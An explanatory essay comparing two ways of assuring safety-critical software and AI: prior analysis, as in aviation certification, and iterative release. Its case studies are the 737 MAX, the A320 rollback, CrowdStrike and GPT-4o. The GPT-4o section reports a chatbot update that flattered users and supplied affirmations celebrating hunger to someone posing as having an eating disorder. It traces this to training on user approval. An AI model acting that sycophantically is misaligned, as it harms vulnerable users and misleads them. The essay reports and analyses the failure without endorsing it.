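# Assuring AI in safety-critical industries by prior analysis or by iterative release

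## Two ways to justify trust in an AI system

A software fault can kill people in aviation, road transport, medicine and nuclear power. Companies in all four industries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their systems, and someone has to justify the belief that these systems are safe enough to use. Engineers call that work assurance. There are broadly two ways to do it. One is to study a system's design until its makers can predict how it will behave, and only then put it into use. The other is to release the system to a few people, watch for problems, fix them, and then release it to more people.

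Aircraft makers work in the first way. In the United States, anyone who wants to make a major change to an approved aircraft design must supply supporting data and show that the change, and every area it affects, still complies with the rules. That is section 21.97 of the federal aviation regulations, as eCFR, the government's online edition, prints it. The British version, in the UK CAA's *21.A.97 Requirements for approval of a major change*, likewise makes approval wait for the demonstration. Where the change is to software, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, the advice in the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) begins with change impact analysis, a study of what else the change could disturb. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

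The developer of an Android app can instead release an update first and gather evidence from its use. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* explains how to send an update to a small percentage of users, picked at random. The developer watches crash reports and user feedback, then raises the percentage or halts the release.

In practice the two approaches overlap. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. Its elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, had the newest software. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, Airbus determined that going back to the previous version would remove the risk. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to do so before the next flight. Aviation relies on analysis before release, but an unsafe version still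 entered service. The industry responded by rolling back the software, which app developers also do, although they plan on needing rollbacks and aviation does not.

### The basic terms

Assurance is the work of justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system will cause harm no more often than a stated limit. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on critical software for decades, give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the limit that extreme risks require. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who builds driver-assistance systems, works toward one failure in 100 million hours. Everyday products such as fridges are not held to such strict limits. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the methods used for those products cannot meet these limits, however hard a team tries,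 so critical systems need different methods.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a slightly different definition: grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. The mention of the lifecycle is useful because a system that was safe when it was approved can become unsafe when its software, users or surroundings change.

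A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm; whether its risk is acceptable is a separate, later judgement. An aircraft pitching down without a command is a hazard, and the faulty code behind it is a cause. Hazards depend on where a system works and what it does there. Software that confuses a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is dangerous in a car but only a nuisance in a photo album. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore want engineers to assure the "safe use of AI" in a particular system rather than "safe AI" on its own. Engineers write down an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) in which they mean the system to work, and their claims apply only within it.

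Safety-critical industries justify trust in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the company that builds or runs the plant has to argue that it has met them. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Critics also point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries have adopted them largely because they look sensible.

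The analysis-first route to assurance relies mainly on understanding and checking a system's design before the system exposes anyone to risk. The iterative-release route relies mainly on releasing a system in steps, observing it in use and correcting it.

### Deterministic, predictable and analysable

Arguments over whether AI should be used in aircraft often depend on whether it is "deterministic", but people use that word for three properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

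A glossary from The Air Current, an aviation publication, defines a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. A system is predictable if someone can say in advance, at least within known bounds, how it will behave in a given situation. It is analysable if someone can show from its design why a property holds in every case covered, including untested ones.

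A toy example helps. Suppose one component of an autopilot computes a command *c*, in degrees, for a control surface, and a second component, a limiter, passes on

g(c) = min(15, max(−15, c)).

If *c* is above 15, the limiter passes on 15, and if *c* is below −15, it passes on −15. Anything in between goes through unchanged. A reader can see from the formula that the result always stays between −15 and 15, without testing any values. If *c* comes from a random number generator, the system is no longer deterministic, because identical sensor readings can produce different commands. Its output is still predictable to within 15 degrees either way, and an engineer can still show why, so analysis does not require determinism.

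Determinism does not make a system analysable, as frozen neural networks show. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using numbers, called parameters, that training has set. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change while it is in use. The Air Current notes that such a model may be deterministic on suitable hardware. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a tiny change to the input can flip the output. Engineers can inspect every parameter, but this will not tell them which tiny changes will flip the output. Nor does determinism prevent mistakes, since a frozen network that takes one particular 30 mph sign for a 60 will make the same mistake every time.

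Running a frozen network on an input is a test, and it shows only how the network behaves on that input. Safety engineers worry about the inputs nobody thought to test, so being able to run the network does not make it predictable in the way they need.

Freezing a model stops its behaviour from changing but doesn't reveal what that behaviour is. *Static vs. Dynamic*, a post in an aviation newsletter, confuses the two when it says of a frozen model, "You understand its behavior completely because it doesn't change." Another newsletter post, *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, points out that removing every source of randomness from a language model would not stop it from inventing citations, because they come from what training rewarded. Freezing does make test results useful for longer, since they will still describe the same model next year, though the world around it may have changed.

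Developers can also predict a system's behavior without analysis. After enough tests on ordinary daytime photographs, a developer may correctly predict that a network will misread roughly one sign in a hundred, without knowing why. This prediction is reliable for photographs like those in the tests. An argument from design can apply beyond the tested conditions, and Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. One could estimate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into a critical arrangement, but it is far more convincing to show that, by design, the core does not hold enough fissile material for such an explosion.

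### Why learned systems strain the analysis-first route

For conventional software, engineers write a specification and then check that the program meets it. Developers of machine learning systems mostly lack such a specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they start instead from a set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x might be an image and each y its correct label. They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, and training searches for a function *h* that approximates it. A conventional check would determine whether *h* agrees with *f* for every possible input, but nobody has written *f* down. The developers know its value only for the *n* example inputs, so they have to argue about whether *h* is right for the rest.

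A single frame of high-definition video contains more than 6 million values. If each can take 256 levels, as is usual, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Most of those frames are meaningless static, but no one can specify exactly which frames a car might encounter. The lack of a specification is also why developers use machine learning here. If a programmer could define a stop sign in terms of pixels, machine learning would not be needed.

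Opacity makes this worse, because showing that a program meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Testers instead use methods that don't require knowledge of the system's inner workings, such as random tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it fail. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods provide very low confidence.

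General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, add two further problems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover what these models can do after training them, whereas the maker of a braking system decides beforehand what it will do. And a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has updated it without notice, so that the safety case describes a model no longer in use. Lee and colleagues say that classical safety cases depend on predictability, by which they mean that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand the components well. A frozen network can produce the same outputs from the same inputs even if engineers don't understand its components well.

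Engineers can partly address this problem by analysing a runtime guard instead of the AI system itself. A runtime guard is a separate, simpler component that checks the system's outputs while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The limiter above is a very small example. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes the approach as "box it in and prove it". It works only to the extent that engineers can specify what counts as unsafe. A 15-degree limit will stop a 40-degree command, but it will let through a 14-degree command even when that command is dangerous in the circumstances.

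### What must be known before release

Developers test and revise their designs on both routes. The assurance process that Paterson and colleagues propose is iterative throughout. When a model fails its checks, the developers rewrite a requirement or collect more data, then train again. App developers can try an update on volunteer testers before releasing it to the public. The routes differ in how much the developers must know before people are exposed. On the analysis-first route, they must be able to explain why dangerous failures will stay below the limit, whereas on the iterative-release route they need to know that the first failures will be tolerable, and that they will notice them and can stop. This is a smaller claim about safety, but it also needs evidence.

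One argument for releasing in steps is that developers cannot foresee everything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through software tools, accepts that safety measures built in during training cannot anticipate every condition of use. It therefore adds monitoring, staged deployment and rollback, which means returning users to the previous version after a fault appears. The other argument concerns cost and delay. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge that people see traditional assurance as slow, expensive and an obstacle to innovation. Delay can also cause harm if a new system is safer than the one it replaces. But Bloomfield and Rushby propose assuring systems continuously, in increments, and with more rigorous arguments. They accept learning from faults in service, as aviation routinely does, but object to relying on it where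 society cannot tolerate the failures involved.

### Five questions

What makes a failure tolerable? Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking at the decision to deploy and asking how much harm could occur before anyone detects that it was a bad one, and whether recovery is possible. They also ask who carries the risk and who gets the benefit. Separated out, these concerns give five questions to put to any case:

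1. How severe is a failure?
2. Can it be reversed?
3. How fast will somebody detect it?
4. How many people are exposed before it is corrected?
5. Who agreed to the risk?

Rolling back software does not undo the effects it has already had. If an app crashes, the user can open it again. In the A320's case, the worst outcome, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), was an elevator movement that might exceed what the aircraft's structure could bear, and a later version could not undo that damage. Some harms that injure nobody are just as permanent, such as the leak of a secret. Restoring the software itself may also take time. When a developer halts a staged rollout on Google's system, the update stops spreading, but users who already have it keep it until they receive a fixed version.

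The expected number of harms from a faulty update is *p* × *n* × *T*, where *p* is the chance that one use causes harm, *n* is the number of uses a day, and *T* is the number of days before the developer stops it. If a fault causes harm once in 10,000 uses of an app with a million uses a day, and the developer takes two days to stop the update, a full release causes about 200 harms and a release to 1 percent of users causes about two. Releasing to a small share of users first works very well if the harm is a frozen screen, but much less well if the harm is a death, because it reduces *n* without making each harm less severe.

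Staging also works poorly on rare faults. A fault that causes harm once in 100 million uses would take about 27 years, on average, to appear in the same 1 percent release, and no developer waits that long to widen a release. Airbus and EASA moved quickly by most standards, and the emergency order came 29 days after the JetBlue incident. By then, about 6,000 aircraft needed the fix, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

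Consent is the hardest of the five to establish. Google does not notify people that they have received a staged update, and airline passengers do not choose their flight-control software, though a regulator is supposed to reject unsafe software on their behalf. Habli and colleagues count this as a form of acceptance, because they hold that the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, should understand the trade-offs and accept them. Such acceptance is harder to find for bystanders like Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

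## Airliner flight software and the 737 MAX

The analysis-first route has its best record in airliner flight software. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify its software against its safety requirements. Yet certified software pushed the nose down in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that together killed 346 people. Whether these crashes contradict the record depends on where in the process the mistake was made.

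### Eight steps for one autopilot function

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the process into eight steps. Their example is an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude, and we will assume that it measures altitude with pressure sensors.

1. The engineers describe the environment: the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and how and how often the sensors fail.
2. They write system requirements, which state what the autopilot must achieve but not how. Here it must keep the aircraft within some range of the chosen altitude.
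3. They analyse hazards. If a sensor falsely reports that the aircraft is too high, the autopilot will pitch the nose down.
4. They write safety requirements. A catastrophic dive must be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of that type, and no single fault may cause one. The engineers might therefore make the autopilot compare two sensors and switch itself off if they disagree.
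5. They validate the safety requirements by checking that these deal with every hazard. Switching off is a new hazard, since the pilots may not notice, so the engineers add a warning. They repeat the analysis until it settles.
6. They specify how the autopilot will work, including how large a disagreement between the sensors counts and what pitch it commands for a given altitude error.
7. They write the code and verify it, which means showing that the specification and the code satisfy the safety requirements.
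8. They put all this evidence together in an assurance case, the broader form of a safety case.

Validating requirements is harder than verifying code. An engineer verifies code by comparing it with the written requirements, and can in principle do this perfectly. Validating the requirements means comparing them with the world, and the engineer will miss any hazard that nobody has thought of.

### How engineers check the code

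Under ARP 4754, a guideline for whole aircraft systems, engineers rate every function by the harm its failure could cause. Functions with the most severe rating, such as flight control, may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a function's rating determines which of five levels its software is assigned, and so how thoroughly engineers must check it.

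| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | Every statement |
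| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | No set share of the code |

The developers also keep the software traceable by linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can then trace any line of code back to the reason it exists. They can also find required functions that are missing and code that meets no requirement.

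The right-hand column of the table describes structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a rule might push the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is high. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.) One test with all three conditions true will run every statement. A second test, with any condition false, will take the decision the other way. Level A needs four tests: one with every condition true, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. Ten conditions joined in this way need 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

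All four tests can pass on an aircraft with a broken sensor. If the sensor gives a falsely high angle of attack, the code pushes the nose down as designed, and even full coverage would not reveal that the reading was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three checks, which they take from a proposed basis for future US aircraft certification:

- Intent: the specification correctly and completely reflects the requirements.
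- Correctness: the code correctly and completely implements the specification.
- Innocuity: any code that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A developer who needs two trigonometric functions may install a whole library, for instance, and has to show that the rest of it is harmless.

None of these checks will reveal a hazard that is missing from the requirements.

### What the safety record covers

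According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers behind this record mainly review code, run tests and use tools that analyse the code without executing it, with very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to problems in validating requirements, which may in turn involve a poor description of the environment, a weak hazard analysis or a failing organisation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, likewise report no recorded commercial crash attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the family of standards that includes DO-178C.

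The word "attributed" matters because when software meets its requirements and the aircraft still crashes, investigators blame the requirements, and the crash does not count against the software. The record also reflects the aircraft's backup hardware and crew, so it cannot show how much the software standard contributed. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, points out that current safety engineering is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a human operator as the last fallback. The designers of the 737 MAX relied heavily on the pilots as that fallback.

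### MCAS and its single sensor

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from some 600,000 pages of records. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to go further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. In a steep test turn, pilots felt the resistance decrease as they pulled back on the control column, but the rules require a smooth response.

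Boeing's remedy was software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down, but only when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying manually. This logic was much like the three-condition rule above. MCAS was predictable and used no machine learning. An engineer with the specification could have worked out what it would do with a false angle-of-attack reading.

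The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors are on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the column.

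### What the hazard assessment missed

Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure, according to the Indonesian accident report as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis and could rely on a single sensor. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that Boeing had used the same principle for non-hazardous functions on other aircraft without trouble.

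The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would treat an unwanted MCAS command as a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots train for, and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, in case some pilots did not recognise the fault fast enough. The House committee found that Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, but an international panel of regulators could not find any studies to support it.

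Boeing was counting on pilots as a backup for the sensor, but the sensor's failure was also likely to make them slower and less effective. The false reading that set off MCAS also made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Boeing had not evaluated how pilots would react to all of this at once.

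MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had analysed single and multiple failures for the old design and decided that it did not need to repeat the analysis for the new one. The table in its hazard assessment still gave the old limit when the aircraft was certified.

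People inside Boeing raised the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could cause MCAS to act on a false reading. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, another warned that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that false readings did not require a redesign. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

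The FAA was poorly placed to catch any of this. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and its knowledge of MCAS was split among different groups. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

Bloomfield and Rushby class the MAX as an egregious example of failed requirements validation, because nobody dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. That is mostly right, but there was some failure of verification too. Boeing's own design requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive, and in both crashes it did. A proper check of intent, comparing the specification with that requirement, should have exposed the conflict. One Boeing engineer also misunderstood the software, believing that MCAS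 would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty. The verification failure happened largely because Boeing's engineers had listed false sensor data as a possible failure but, on their own judgement, left it unanalysed.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that learned components mainly make specification and verification difficult, and those are the steps aviation does well. Using a neural network also doesn't make the steps that failed on the MAX any easier.

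### Two crashes and a redesign

The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to one of the airline's new 737s. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta.

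The following morning, October 29, 2018, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without a response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move. On March 10, 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people.

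Boeing was not solely responsible. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). They also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). But badly repaired sensors and slow or confused pilots are part of an airliner's environment, and engineers are supposed to account for them in the first step.

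The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after every other civil aviation authority had, and let it return in November 2020. The new MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the column. Airlines also had to give pilots simulator training on MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). More outsiders checked the work this time. According to the FAA's timeline (2022), a board that included NASA and Air Force experts, none of them involved in the original certification, reviewed the changes. Europe's regulator also did its own design review.

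### The price of changing one line

Assurance makes even a one-line change to flight software slow and expensive. After the change impact analysis, the engineer must trace the line to its requirements, have it reviewed, rerun the tests and measure coverage again. If the aircraft's behaviour changes, the hazard analysis has to be reopened, and a regulator may have to approve the result. Much of this work is the same for one line as for a hundred. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that an MCAS fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". It took almost two years, though by then the FAA was requiring repairs to more than MCAS.

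The expense of reopening an analysis can make aircraft less safe, because it gives engineers a reason to decide that a change does not require it and managers a reason to describe a new function as an old one. Boeing did both with MCAS, and a cheaper process might have caught more of the system's flaws.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assurance can help engineers innovate if it starts with the design instead of being added afterwards. An early safety case will have gaps, so they would have engineers mark each one with a placeholder claim that has no evidence yet. Engineers would also record every serious doubt and keep it in the case until someone refutes it or knowingly accepts the risk. The engineer's December 2015 question about a single sensor is such a doubt, and Boeing would have had to answer it with evidence before certification if it had used this kind of safety case. Engineers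 can also reduce the cost of changes by separating critical code from the rest, so that less code needs the most expensive checks.

I find no reason in the MAX story to think this would work without people willing to press the doubts.

 The meeting of June 2016 did consider false readings, after all, and dismissed them.

### Learning from service

The aviation industry also learns from aircraft in use. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. The emergency order on the A320's software and the order that returned the MAX to service were both airworthiness directives. In the MAX order, the FAA (2020) described the danger that a single false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands.

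The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe gives engineers a good chance of seeing a fault before it kills anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

MCAS broke the single-fault rule. The flight on which the third pilot intervened was the one warning of the problem, but the captain logged several alerts without mentioning that the crew had cut power to the stabilizer, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

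After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. According to the House committee, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a software fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or roughly one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, the few hundred aircraft then flying together had only about a 2 percent chance of a crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected the fix.

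That estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA had accepted the risk on passengers' behalf and badly underestimated it.

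## The GPT-4o rollback and the CrowdStrike outage

Companies that run apps and websites expect some updates to be faulty, so they release them in a way that lets them withdraw a faulty one before it reaches many people. OpenAI followed much of this procedure in April 2025 but still released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped the procedure for one type of file and crashed millions of computers, including some at hospitals and airlines.

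### How a staged release works

Suppose an email company wants to replace its spam filter.

1. Engineers test the new filter offline, on stored messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. They can count its mistakes, but only on old mail.
2. They run it in shadow mode. The new filter processes live mail and the engineers record its decisions, but only the old filter's decisions take effect. Nobody loses a message. Nobody can react to the new filter either, which is a bigger drawback with a chatbot, because people can't respond to replies they never see.
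3. They switch a small share of users, perhaps 1 percent, to the new filter. Engineers call this first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
4. They compare the versions. In an A/B test, a computer assigns users at random to the old or the new filter, so a large difference in complaints probably comes from the filter and not from the users.
5. They widen the release and keep monitoring complaints, crashes and other signs of trouble.
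6. They stop if a measurement crosses a threshold, such as a 20 percent rise in legitimate messages that users rescue from the spam folder. The company should set the threshold beforehand, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result.
7. They roll back to the old filter, which they must have kept ready to run. Any messages that the new one deleted may be gone for good.

The subtler a fault is, the more people the company has to expose to it to detect it. Suppose one user in 1,000 complains about the old filter on a given day, and two in 1,000 complain about the new one. With 1,000 users on each, the company expects one complaint against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 on each, it expects 100 against 200, and chance typically moves such counts by only 10 or 15.

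Many companies release an update to one group, or ring, at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a process in which engineers hold an update in each ring for some "bake-in time" while they collect data. If each ring lasts only a day, engineers will still miss a fault that takes a week to appear.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, and intends it to help society adapt to AI as well as to catch bugs. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", and that this takes time because society and technology shape each other. On this view, people adapt better to a series of small steps than to one large one.

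The other part of the case is that developers learn from releasing systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so developers also have to test systems in the real world. OpenAI worked differently in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses, a worry Altman now calls misplaced. OpenAI says it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. Developers can then learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

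Iterative deployment works only to the extent that the next system resembles the current one, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. The company says it might test a model in secure settings or limit it to trusted users if the risks became unacceptable. Altman says iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

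Altman also expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict, and treats this as a reason to deploy them iteratively. But this unpredictability makes iterative deployment harder to justify, because developers still have to predict that the first failures will be tolerable.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's statement seemed to favour releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Aviation instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a system is safe before it enters service.

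In another post, OpenAI compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts and other systems around it. But carmakers had been selling cars for half a century before seatbelts became standard, and a great many people died in the meantime. No regulator would accept deaths on that scale from a new airliner.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, producing responses that users wanted to hear even when these validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in detail.

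OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

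Before release, the offline tests generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

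OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by the same thing, so a model that flattered people would tend to do well in both training and testing. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have made the result look more convincing.

OpenAI had a written requirement against sycophancy but did not test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, has a whole section against it. The traceability that airliner software requires would have exposed the missing test, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to measure flattery, which is much harder to define than a 15-degree limit.

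The update reached everyone by Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People were exposed to the flattery for about five days, though less severely after Sunday.

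That is fast compared with the MAX, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 were likely to act on a dangerous reply, that would be 5,000 people, and a test group of 10,000 would probably include none of them.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same answer and acted on it on Saturday, and restoring the old model on Tuesday would not have helped them. A user pleased with such an answer is also unlikely to report it.

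OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, which weakens the argument that releasing in steps gives society time to adapt.

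The episode is also weaker evidence than it first appears that real use reveals what laboratory tests miss. Users exposed the fault, but OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong before launch. Real use taught the company more about its users. OpenAI said that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier, which no laboratory test would have shown.

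### One file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect most of what happens and is harder for attackers to disable. An error in an ordinary program usually closes that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike already released Falcon's code in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out files of rules for detecting new kinds of attack, which it regarded as configuration, not code. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Adam Meyers, a senior vice president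 at CrowdStrike, testified that it released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent them to all customers in one session. Falcon includes machine learning, but these rules were separate from it.

One type of rule had 21 fields to match against activity on the computer. Because of a mistake in a version released in February 2024, Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. On July 19 a new rule required a specific value in field 21. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the rule because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

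Engineers had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and four earlier rules of this type had worked on customers' machines. CrowdStrike cites those successes as one reason it trusted the new rule. But the tests and the earlier rules had all used the wildcard, so their success was poor evidence of how a rule without it would behave.

Analysis would have been easier than testing here, because comparing 21 with 20 is enough to find the mistake. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a check that makes this comparison, and it put the check into use eight days later. The check covers every rule of a given type, including future ones. The company also made Falcon confirm that a list is long enough before reading from it. Much like a runtime guard, this prevents the crash even if a bad rule gets through.

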